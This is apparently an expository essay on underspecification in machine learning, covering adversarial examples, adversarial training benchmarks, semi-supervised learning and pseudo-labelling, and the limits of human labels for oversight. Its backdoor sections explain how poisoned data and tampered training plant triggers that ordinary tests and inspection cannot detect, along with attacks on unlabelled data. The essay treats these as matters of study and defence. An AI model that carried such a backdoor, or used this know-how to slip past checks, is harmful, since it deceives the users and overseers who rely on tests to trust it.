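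He also built a task in which vulnerability comes from the limits of the training data. Each image is all black or all white apart from a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel were then enough to change its answer on nearly all test images. When he stopped the training early, the network was robust.

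Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant to claim only that fixing bugs would not be enough, not that adversarial examples are never bugs. Nakkiran's results don't contradict that claim, but his objection to their definition is harder to dismiss. He points out that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural data, so by their definition every dataset has non-robust features. The definition alone therefore doesn't distinguish patterns that really occur in photographs from functions that merely coincide with them, and the evidence for real patterns has to come from the experiments.

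Other explanations appeal to geometry. Suppose inputs follow a standard bell curve in each of 3,072 dimensions, and a classifier mislabels 1% of them. A theorem about bell curves implies that, for any such classifier, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of a mislabeled one. A typical input has length 55, so a change of about 4% of that length is enough to cause an error. This argument makes adversarial examples nearly unavoidable for any imperfect classifier, but real photographs are not distributed this way. High dimension also can't be the full explanation, because ordinary training on the filtered images, which have just as many pixels, produced a much more robust classifier. That result is also evidence that a defect in the training method isn't the only cause, although Engstrom and colleagues accept geometry and finite data as further causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs,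 They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and the features interfere with one another.

### Backdoors and the silence of ordinary tests

By poisoning training data, an attacker can influence which rule the model learns. One kind of poisoning creates a backdoor, where the model behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In fully labelled data, the attacker does this by pairing the trigger with the desired output in some training examples. Lohn imagines a system that learns from past orders how many parts to send to each factory. Someone who can alter those records could teach it to follow a large shipment of screws to one country with a small shipment of oil to another. Attackers can also poison unlabelled data or the data used to fine-tune a language model.

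An ordinary test doesn't reveal the backdoor because the trigger doesn't occur in it, so the clean rule and the backdoored rule get the same score. If the test examples come from the poisoned collection, the backdoored model could even score higher than the clean one, because a few of those examples would have the attacker's labels.

The planted labels are wrong, and an engineer who found them could correct them. But users often buy a trained model and never see how its supplier produced it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. The company could then sell applicants a service that changes the last digits of the amount they request so that the bank approves the loan.

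Goldwasser and colleagues prove that undetectable backdoors exist in two settings, each under its own assumptions. Such a backdoor lets anyone with a secret key slightly change any input so that the classifier gives the opposite output. They call it undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one.

In the more general setting, the user can submit inputs to the model but can't inspect its inner workings. A dishonest supplier can then put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist, as cryptographers widely assume. Anyone can check such a signature, but only the holder of a key can produce one. Without the key, it would be computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Someone who has seen backdoored inputs still can't make a new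 one, and the backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent.

In the other setting, the user can read all the weights and the training data. The supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. The proof for this setting covers much simpler models than those in common use. One is a linear model trained on random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen waves of the input. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. A similar result for neural networks with a single layer of random units assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random network of connections. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training algorithms allow such backdoors.

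In the two-sensor example, training randomly settled on one of the sets of weights that fit the data. Here, the attacker chooses the set and makes the choice look random.

The result also limits what anyone can learn by inspecting a finished model. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and someone found an undetectable backdoor for it. The backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example for every input, but any efficient check that accepted the honestly trained classifiers would accept it too. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider remedies that don't require detection. A user could demand proof that the supplier ran the training correctly with properly random numbers, but this takes a lot of extra work and helps little if the supplier also designs the method. A user could also add random noise to every input, but this requires a known limit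 on how much the attacker changes the input.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that the asymmetry between attacker and defender disappears if the attacker's secret can enter the model only through the labels of the training data. The backdoor works only if the model learns from the labelled examples which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can rerun the same procedure and get a model that recognises the trigger as accurately as the attacker's does. If the trigger condition is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way either. The result is consistent with that of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker controls the random numbers or the model itself. Detecting poisoning is still not easy, because the defender first has to obtain representative examples with the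 trigger.

### Requiring the output to stay the same

Since the labels leave open how a model should respond to small changes, engineers can state it explicitly:

$$F(x+\delta) = F(x) \quad\text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

This is a partial specification, like the one-pixel shift that Salay and Czarnecki discuss. It covers far more cases than anyone could label. With a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so it specifies the output for as many as $10^{3780}$ variants of a single photograph.

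Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, builds the requirement into the objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst allowed variant of each example:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. In practice, the training program repeatedly looks for a variant that the current model handles badly and trains on it with the original label. The written requirement thus works by generating more labelled examples. It remains subject to the usual gap between training and test images, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network whose accuracy under attack on unseen images peaked partway through training and then fell.

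RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks such models mostly by testing them with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the standard tool. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 models on RobustBench's four main lists with ordinary models. The table shows the model Bunzel lists as most robust in each case. An image counts as correct under attack only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the set.

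| Images and limit | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The attacks in the first row still succeed on about one in five of the images the model would otherwise get right. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024. The exact order at the top is uncertain, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different model first for CIFAR-10.

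The last column overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models have different designs and some used far more data. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, robust models lose an average of 7.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit and 3.5 under the $\ell_2$ limit. The average loss is 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons use a similar design because they lack an exact match. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, we should expect some loss, because a robust model can't rely on certain features that do predict the label. They also describe artificial data on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so the loss isn't mathematically necessary in every task.

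A model that withstands AutoAttack may still fail against a better attack. Certification replaces the search for attacks with a proof. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, the model classifies many copies of the image with random noise added, and the most common answer becomes the output. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies get that answer, no change of $\ell_2$ size below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the output, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the guaranteed distance is 0.58. The program can only estimate $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

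### What the requirement leaves out

A model that gives the same answer to every image satisfies the requirement perfectly, so the requirement is useful only together with labels. A detector that misses every wheelchair user can also satisfy it, as long as small changes to the image never make the detector find one.

The limit on size excludes many changes that people would consider harmless. Moving a picture one pixel to the right can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white, which is a change of 1, while the limit is 8/255 (about 0.031) per number. Lohn describes a 2019 demonstration in which the Chinese company Tencent made a Tesla swerve by putting a small sticker on the road. A sticker can change a few pixels by much more than that limit. Engstrom and colleagues agree that changes within such limits are a very small part of what models should withstand.

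The requirement can even be wrong. Suppose a pedestrian at night differs from the dark background by at most 8/255 in every pixel. An allowed change can then erase the pedestrian, so the model is required to give the same output whether or not the pedestrian is there. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would avoid this case but permit more attacks. To choose $\varepsilon$ well, the designer needs to know which differences matter, and for pedestrians that is much of what the model was supposed to learn from the labelled photographs.

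Dreossi and colleagues criticise most work on robustness for ignoring what the whole system has to do. Not every adversarial example leads to harm, so they propose searching for those that make the system break its specification. The search would use meaningful changes to a scene as well as small changes to pixels. In Lohn's example, an attacker makes a car's vision model mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. The car may still stop if its radar detects crossing traffic or its instructions forbid crossing a blind intersection at high speed.

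## Semi-supervised learning, where most answers are missing

Carlini (2021) argues in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that training on mostly unlabelled inputs makes underspecification worse. In his account, labelled examples show a model what to do but not how, and semi-supervised learning leaves even the "what" incomplete because the model also trains on its own answers.

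Whether he is right depends partly on the comparison. Leaving labels out can only increase the number of rules that fit, compared with labelling the whole collection. But keeping the unlabelled inputs rather than throwing them away doesn't change which rules fit. In the ten-feature task, $2^{124}$ rules fit the 900 labelled inputs, and adding the other 124 inputs without labels rules out none of them. Unlabelled inputs can only change which of these rules a learning method prefers, and only if the method assumes something about how inputs and labels are related.

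### Smoothness, clusters and manifolds

The smoothness assumption is that two inputs should get similar outputs if they are close together in a region where inputs are common. In a yes/no task, the boundary between the two outputs should then run through regions where inputs are rare. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) lists this as a separate assumption, called low-density separation.

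The cluster assumption is that inputs form separate clumps and that inputs in the same clump mostly share a label. If the unlabelled pictures fall into two clumps, one labelled picture from each is enough to label them all.

The manifold assumption concerns how to measure closeness. Suppose someone photographs a car on a turntable. Each small picture is 3,072 numbers, but only the angle varies, so the pictures lie along a closed curve in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Views from the front and the back may differ in almost every pixel, yet a chain of intermediate views connects them. The unlabelled pictures show where the curve runs, so a method that measures distance along it can carry a label from the front view to the back view.

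*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with points that form two interlocking crescents. Only a few of the points are labelled, and a network trained on those alone draws a boundary that doesn't follow the crescents. The unlabelled points show where the crescents lie, so a good method can draw the boundary between them.

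These assumptions are general statements that cover unlabelled inputs, so they partly describe the task. But they are the same for every task and contain nothing specific to pedestrians. If the carmaker's film includes wheelchair users but no labelled frame does, the wheelchair users may form a small clump of their own. The cluster assumption doesn't determine that clump's label. In practice, the clump may get the label of the nearest labelled clump, which could be bicycles.

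### Pseudo-labels and the confidence threshold

By 2021, according to Carlini, all the leading methods worked by giving unlabelled inputs pseudo-labels, which are a model's own guesses, used as if they were the right answers. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, described one of the simplest. A training step with their usual settings goes like this:

1. The program takes 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones.
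2. It trains the model on the labelled images in the ordinary way, after flipping some of them left to right and shifting them by up to 12.5%.
3. It alters each unlabelled image in the same mild way, and the model outputs a probability for every class.
4. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes the image's pseudo-label. Otherwise the program ignores the image in this step.
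5. The program makes a heavily distorted copy of each image that passed, using random image transformations and blanking out a patch. It then trains the model to output the pseudo-label for the distorted copy.

The loss on the unlabelled images is

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{448}\sum_{b=1}^{448} \mathbb{1}\big(\max q_b \ge 0.95\big)\,\big(-\ln p_b\big),$$

where $q_b$ lists the probabilities for the mildly altered image, $p_b$ is the probability of the pseudo-label on the distorted copy, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if not. The program adds this to the loss on the labelled images and repeats the step about a million times. Suppose the model gives an image a 97% probability of being a dog, and its distorted copy 60%. The loss for this image is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$, and training raises the 60%. If the animal is really a cat, the loss is still 0.51 and training still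 raises the 60%.

Few images pass the threshold at first. More pass as the model becomes more confident, so the labels gradually spread from the labelled images.

On ordinary tests this works very well. With 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images, 25 per class, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 49.8% for an older form of pseudo-labelling. Carlini gives an error rate of 3.6% for a standard network trained with every label. With 40 labels, FixMatch's average error was between 11% and 14%, depending on the kind of distortion. For one kind, results across five splits of the data had a spread of 3.4 percentage points with 40 labels and 0.05 with 4,000. With only 40 labels, then, the outcome depends noticeably on which images are labelled.

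Sohn and colleagues also supplied information through their choice of distortions. They flipped images left to right in every dataset except SVHN, which contains house numbers, presumably because a mirrored car is still a car but a mirrored 2 is no longer a 2. Salay and Czarnecki recommend writing down this kind of invariance, which here came from people rather than from the unlabelled images.

### Four labelled images and a thousand without labels

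*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand to illustrate a tie between two cues. Suppose a designer wants to sort the animals and has four labelled photographs, two of each kind, and 1,000 unlabelled ones. In 900 of the unlabelled photographs the animal is in its usual setting, and the other 100 show cows on sand or camels on grass.

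The rules "label by shape" and "label by background" both fit the four labelled photographs. Suppose that background is the stronger cue for the network, as the lidar was after the change of units, and supplies 80% of its output, so that background adds or subtracts 4 from the network's score for an answer and shape adds or subtracts 1. A score of $m$ gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. When the cues agree on an answer, its score is 5 and the network's confidence in it is 99.3%. When they conflict, the answer that matches the background has a score of 3, and the confidence is still 95.3%.

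The 100 conflicting photographs therefore pass the threshold of 95%, and every one of them gets the wrong label. The training set now looks like this:

| Photographs | Number | Fit "label by shape" | Fit "label by background" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled by a person | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pseudo-labelled, cues agree | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Pseudo-labelled, cues conflict | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All | 1,004 | 904 | 1,004 |

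The original labels didn't determine which cue to use. After pseudo-labelling, the intended rule appears to be wrong on 10% of the training set, and the other rule appears to be perfect. The task was underspecified because information was missing, and it is now misspecified because some of the added information is wrong, even though the designer made no labelling mistakes.

Further training strengthens the preference for background. If all 1,004 photographs count equally under the usual logistic loss, the 904 in which the cues agree raise the weight on shape, and the other 100 lower it. These effects balance when shape contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(904/100)$, or about 1.1, to the score. Background's contribution keeps growing, so shape's share of the output falls towards zero, whereas it would have stayed at 20% with the four labelled photographs alone.

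A threshold only delays this outcome. Earlier in training, when all the scores are lower, the 900 easy photographs pass and the 100 conflicting ones do not. But training on the 900 raises the scores until the others pass too. If both cues were equally strong, the conflicting photographs would get a confidence of 50% and never pass, and the tie would remain. If shape supplied 80% of the output, all 100 would get the right label, and training on them would strengthen the intended rule. In this example, pseudo-labelling strengthens whichever cue the network already relied on more.

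This situation is likely even if the designer picks four labelled photographs at random from the same collection, because the chance that none of them contains a conflict is $0.9^4$, or 66%. With 40 photographs, the chance falls to 1.5%. This supports the simplest form of Carlini's claim, since fewer labels leave more ties unbroken.

### Using disagreement to choose what to label

The same 100 photographs are also the most useful part of the collection, because they show that an animal's shape can appear without its usual background. An engineer can compare two rules on the 1,000 photographs without any labels and find where the rules give different answers. One correct label for a cow on sand then rules out "label by background".

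Lee and colleagues turned this into a method. They train one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which has to fit the labelled examples. A penalty also pushes the heads towards giving different answers on the unlabelled inputs. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of these inputs for which one head answers $a$ and another answers $b$, the penalty is their mutual information,

$$\sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

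which is zero when the answers of one head carry no information about the answers of the other. Rewarding simple disagreement would not work as well. A head that always gave the opposite answer to another would disagree with it everywhere while relying on the same cue. Lee and colleagues can also add a term that keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, so that no head gives the same answer to everything.

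Next, the program ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' answers differ, and a person labels the few at the top. The head with the most correct answers on these becomes the final model. In the example above, one label is enough if the program chooses the photograph this way. If it chooses at random, it needs 22 photographs for a 90% chance of including a conflict.

To test the method, Lee and colleagues used photographs of birds in which every labelled waterbird was over water and every labelled land bird over land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where each method did worst. With two heads and 16 requested labels, their method reached 82.4%. Two separately trained networks reached 36.0%, even when the researchers used requested labels in the same way to choose between them. Both networks had apparently learned to rely on the background, so neither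 was a good choice. With four labels from the new photographs, the method also did better than two ways of further training an ordinary network on 128 labels.

A harder test is Camelyon17, a collection of 455,954 labelled and 600,030 unlabelled tissue images. The model has to recognise tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no labelled data.

| Method | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|
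| Simple pseudo-labelling | 67.7% |
| FixMatch | 71.0% |
| NoisyStudent | 86.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | 90.4% |

Self-labelling did not always do badly here, since NoisyStudent also trains on a model's own labels. The method of Lee and colleagues did not always do best, either. On a collection of celebrity portraits, its accuracy for the worst-served group was 55.0%, while a competing method reached 81.1% when its designers could tune it using group labels and 40.6% when they could not.

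The penalty should also work best on collections where the two rules often conflict. In the example with cows and camels, the two rules we want to find agree on 900 of the 1,000 photographs. If half of the animals are cows, the rules' mutual information is 0.37, not zero, and the heads could reduce it by disagreeing on another 400 photographs, on which both rules are right. Conflicts were common in one of the tests, where the unlabelled images paired handwritten digits with vehicles at random. The method scored over 75% on these images, while ordinary training did no better than guessing.

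For the digits and vehicles, a person could also choose a head without labelling anything new. A heat map of a training image showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Both heads give that image the same label, but anyone given the explicit description "classify the vehicle" can use the heat map to pick the right one. Either method requires a person who knows the right answer or the right cue.

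### What unlabelled inputs can guarantee

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál compared learners with and without unlabelled inputs. They concluded, roughly, that unlabelled inputs can't improve the theoretical guarantee for a given number of labels without very strong assumptions about how the labels are distributed.

A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the designer knows that the right output copies one of ten features. By the formula for a list of rules fixed in advance, 691 labelled examples are enough for an error rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence. Now suppose the unlabelled inputs show that the features fall into two groups and that features in the same group always agree. Only two distinct rules remain for inputs from this source, and the formula gives 530 examples. The reduction is modest because the number of examples grows only with the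 logarithm of the number of rules. The calculation also doesn't cover inputs from another source, where two features from the same group may disagree.

The cluster assumption can fail even when conditions look ideal. Ben-David and colleagues show that common methods may perform poorly when the data come from just two groups, each with a single peak and a single label. Suppose that both labels are equally common and that their inputs follow bell curves of equal width, centred 1.8 standard deviations apart. The best boundary is halfway between the centres and gives the right label 82% of the time. But curves this close merge into a single hump that peaks at that same point, so the best boundary runs through the densest region. A method that places the boundary in a sparse region would move it away from the halfway point.

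Other theorists are more optimistic. Singh et al. (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, found large classes of problems in which semi-supervised learning does significantly better than learning from labels alone. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* also gives a result against the belief that, without special assumptions, unlabeled data only marginally reduces the number of labels needed. These results are compatible with the pessimistic ones, which concern worst-case guarantees.

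Unlabelled inputs can also do harm. Cozman and Cohen (2006), in *Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied generative classifiers, which model how the inputs of each class are distributed and then choose the class that makes a new input most likely. If a share $\lambda$ of a large collection is labelled, fitting such a model by maximum likelihood amounts to choosing the settings $\theta$ that maximise

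$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_\theta(x,y)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_\theta(x)\big].$$

The first term measures how well the model fits inputs together with their labels, and the second measures how well it fits inputs alone. If the model can represent the true distribution, the true settings maximise both terms, and unlabelled inputs help to find them. If it can't, the two terms may favour different settings. As the number of unlabelled inputs grows, $\lambda$ shrinks and the second term dominates.

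For example, suppose a model represents frames with pedestrians by one bell curve and empty frames by another, but the biggest difference between frames is whether they were filmed by day or night. If every frame has a label, the model has to fit its curves to pedestrians and empty roads as best it can. If nearly all the labels are missing, it can fit the data better by placing one curve on day and the other on night, and the few labels only determine which curve is called "pedestrian". Adding more unlabeled frames then makes the detector worse.

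### Whether the label causes the input

One way to predict when unlabelled inputs will help is to ask whether the inputs cause the output or the output causes the inputs. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2012) calls the first kind of task causal and the second anticausal. Predicting house prices from neighbourhood features is causal, while predicting breast cancer from laboratory measurements is anticausal because the disease affects the measurements.

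Their argument assumes that nature "chooses" causes independently of the mechanism that turns causes into effects. In a causal task, unlabelled inputs give information about the distribution of the causes, $P(x)$. The learner wants the mechanism, $P(y \mid x)$. If the two are independent, even perfect knowledge of $P(x)$ reveals nothing about it. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) concludes that semi-supervised learning should then be impossible. In an anticausal task, the inputs are a mixture of what each output produces,

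$$P(x) = \sum_y P(y)\,P(x \mid y),$$

so their distribution can carry traces of the labels. If a disease shifts a measurement upwards, for instance, the measurements may form two humps before anyone has diagnosed a single patient.

Schölkopf and colleagues checked this prediction against earlier results. Unlabelled inputs reduced the error on all seven datasets they classed as anticausal or mixed (p = 0.0156, the smallest value their test can give with seven datasets). On nine causal datasets, unlabelled inputs usually helped little (p = 0.65). There were few datasets, and the researchers classified them themselves. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) later reported the same pattern in language tasks, based on one experiment and a survey of published results. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) connects this pattern with the assumptions described above, which also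 rely on $P(x)$ being informative about $P(y \mid x)$.

The causal argument shows where information about labels may exist, but the learner can't use it to determine which labels the designer meant. The pixels in a photograph of a cow on grass depend on both the animal and the background, so unlabelled photographs may form clusters by animal and equally real clusters by background.

### Unlabelled images of other things

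Researchers usually test semi-supervised methods by hiding most of the labels in a fully labelled dataset. Every unlabelled example then belongs to one of the classes the model has to recognise. Oliver and colleagues point out that this is often untrue in practice. For example, if someone wants a model to recognise ten particular people and adds a large set of unlabelled faces from elsewhere, almost none of those faces will belong to the ten.

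Oliver and colleagues simulated the problem with the six animal classes in CIFAR-10, using 400 labelled images of each. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and they varied how many of those four were among the six animals. When too few of them were, some methods did worse than the same network trained without any unlabelled images. A method that assigns pseudo-labels has to put a picture of a truck into one of the six animal classes, so any pseudo-label it assigns is wrong. They didn't readjust the methods' settings for this experiment, and they concede that doing so might have reduced the harm.

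Oliver and colleagues also found that the usual comparisons exaggerated the benefit of unlabelled data. One earlier paper reported that a semi-supervised method cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 12.4% with 4,000 labels. When they tuned the ordinary network as carefully as the semi-supervised one, the same method cut the error from 20.3% to 16.4%. A larger network with no unlabelled data had an error of 13.4%, close to the best semi-supervised result on the smaller network (13.1%). Pretraining on labelled ImageNet photographs reduced the error to 12.1%. All these experiments predate FixMatch, which had an error of 4.3% with 4,000 labels, so they no longer show how much unlabelled data can achieve.

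Their warning about testing still applies. Researchers who save money on labels also have few left for checking the result. Oliver and colleagues calculate that measuring a model's error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 labelled test images. Their bound is cautious, so fewer may be enough, but the semi-supervised methods they compared often differed by only about a point, and most were trained on 4,000 labels or fewer.

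### Poisoned inputs without labels

An attacker who poisons labelled data usually has to get past whoever checks the labels. With unlabelled data, the attacker supplies only inputs, and the model supplies the wrong labels. Carlini tested whether an attacker could make a model give one particular image a chosen wrong label. Across three methods and three image collections, the attack succeeded in 67% of trials when the planted inputs made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and in 91% when they made up 0.5%. The models' accuracy on ordinary test images didn't fall. Comparable attacks on fully labelled collections had required controlling about 1% of the data.

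The more accurate methods were easier to attack. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.2% of the unlabelled data made the attack work more than 80% of the time against the three most accurate methods. It rarely worked against four older ones. Carlini suggests that better methods extract more meaning from unlabelled inputs, which would also make them more sensitive to poisoned ones.

He also varied the number of labels, which helps show whether missing labels are to blame. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack on a method called MixMatch succeeded in five of eight trials with 40 labels and in one of eight with 4,000. For another method the count fell from five to two, but for FixMatch it was seven both times. More labels seem to help some methods resist the attack, but eight trials are too few to measure by how much.

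In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) planted backdoors in the same way. They assumed that the attacker knows the classes and the training method but has none of the training data and doesn't know the network's design. After they poisoned 0.2% of the training data, the models gave the attacker's label to more than 80% of test images containing the trigger, for most combinations of dataset and training method. The models labeled images without the trigger correctly about as often as before. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) also found such attacks consistently effective.

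Checking every unlabelled input by hand is a defence, but it takes nearly as much work as labelling them. Carlini instead tracked how the model's guesses changed during training and looked for images whose guesses depended on only a few others. This separated the planted images from the rest perfectly in every task he tried. However, it requires training the model twice, and he expects later attacks to defeat it. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that five existing defences did not stop their backdoors.

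These attacks are the strongest evidence for Carlini's claim, but they don't show that ordinary unlabelled data misleads a model. Attackers plant inputs that they expect the model to mislabel or learn the wrong cue from.

### Unlabelled data that made models more robust

The most direct evidence against the claim comes from work on adversarial examples. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) began by observing that robustness requires a model's prediction to stay the same when its input changes slightly. This condition, $F(x+\delta) = F(x)$, contains no label, so one can impose it on any input.

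They trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and used it to pseudo-label 500,000 more. Then they trained a new network on all 550,000 images, with a loss that also penalises changes in the output when the image changes within the allowed limit. The table gives results for changes of at most 8/255 to each number in the image.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
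|---|---|---|
| Robust, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary, with the same unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0% |

The unlabelled images improved both figures for robust training. Ordinary training on the same images produced the most accurate model on unaltered photographs, but that model had no robustness. The difference between 62.5% and 0% comes from the explicit stability requirement, and the half a million extra images improved robustness only when combined with it.

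The missing labels made little difference to accuracy under attack. On SVHN house numbers, adding 531,000 pseudo-labelled images raised that accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and using the true labels instead added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result with only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Adding unlabelled images raised accuracy under attack by 21.7 points, over 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled ones.

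Carmon and colleagues also prove a version of this for two classes whose inputs follow bell curves in many dimensions. A few labelled examples are enough for moderate accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robustness takes many more examples, but nearly all of the extra ones can be unlabelled. Their proof requires 72 times as many unlabelled inputs as the labelled examples they replace, which is practical only if unlabelled inputs are easy to obtain.

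That proof holds even if the classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels is wrong a third of the time, yet in the example with cows and camels, errors in only 10% of the pseudo-labels ruined the result. The errors considered in the proof are scattered and largely cancel out when the program averages over many inputs, whereas the errors about the cows and camels all follow the background, so together they look like evidence for a rule.

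### The condition that decides

For two rules that fit the labelled examples equally well, we can state exactly when pseudo-labels favour the intended one. Suppose the rules disagree on a share $q$ of the unlabelled inputs, and a share $r$ of the pseudo-labels on those inputs is right. Assume that both rules match the pseudo-labels everywhere else and that there are only two possible outputs. The intended rule then matches a share $1 - q(1-r)$ of all the pseudo-labels, and its rival matches $1 - qr$. The intended rule does better when

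$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Unlabelled data therefore narrows the gap when the model's guesses are mostly right on the inputs where the tied rules disagree, and widens it when they are mostly wrong there. If the collection contains no such inputs, the tie remains. The overall accuracy of the pseudo-labels is a poor guide to $r$. In the example of the cows and camels, overall accuracy was 90%, while $r$ was zero.

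This also explains the results of Carmon and colleagues. A robust rule and a fragile one may agree on nearly all natural photographs and disagree on slightly altered ones. Ordinary training on pseudo-labels never includes the altered images, so it does not favour either rule. Robust training generates altered images and gives each the pseudo-label of the original, which is usually right because the labelled images were already enough to train an accurate classifier. Here $r$ is high because a person wrote down that small changes to an image should not change its label.

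Estimating $r$ takes only a few labels. A person can label 16 inputs chosen at random from those on which two candidate rules disagree. If $r$ is one half or lower, the chance that at least 12 of the 16 pseudo-labels are right is less than 4%. Finding a rival rule to compare with is harder. Lee and colleagues' method can find one that disagrees with the intended rule on the unlabelled inputs, but not one that disagrees only on inputs the collection lacks.

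## Training when nobody can supply the right answers

A designer needs a few correct answers from a person to check whether pseudo-labels favour the intended rule. People can easily label photographs of cows and camels, but they may be unable to tell whether a very long program written by another model is safe to run.

### Missing answers and unknowable ones

A label is merely missing if somebody could supply it but nobody has, usually because of the cost. Here, a target is unknowable if no available person can judge it reliably. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) makes a similar distinction. Semi-supervised learning saves human effort, but effort is no longer the main problem once people can't tell whether a system is acting in their interest.

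More labels fix the first problem because each correct label eliminates the rules that contradict it. They don't fix the second. The rules "is the program safe?" and "would an engineer call the program safe?" disagree only on programs that the engineer misjudges. If the engineer labels 1,000 programs and misjudges 30, the first rule matches 970 of the labels and the second matches all 1,000. With ten times as many programs, the figures are about 9,700 and 10,000. In the notation of the previous section, $r$ is zero however many labels the engineer adds. Leaving out the difficult programs avoids the wrong labels, but then both rules fit equally well, so the designer has to choose between a misspecified task and an underspecified one.

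Careless mistakes are easier to deal with. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts errors due to limited time, attention or care as tractable. For example, if three engineers each make mistakes on 5% of the programs, independently, a majority vote is wrong on only 0.7%. A vote doesn't help if all three engineers miss the same kind of bug. The same paper also describes situations where people aren't shown what makes an output good or bad, and taking more care doesn't help then.

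### Rewards seen in only some episodes

In reinforcement learning, the missing information is the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that should be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting its work for a few hours. Because nobody has time to do that after every cleaning, the paper proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward in only a small fraction of episodes, although its performance in all of them counts.

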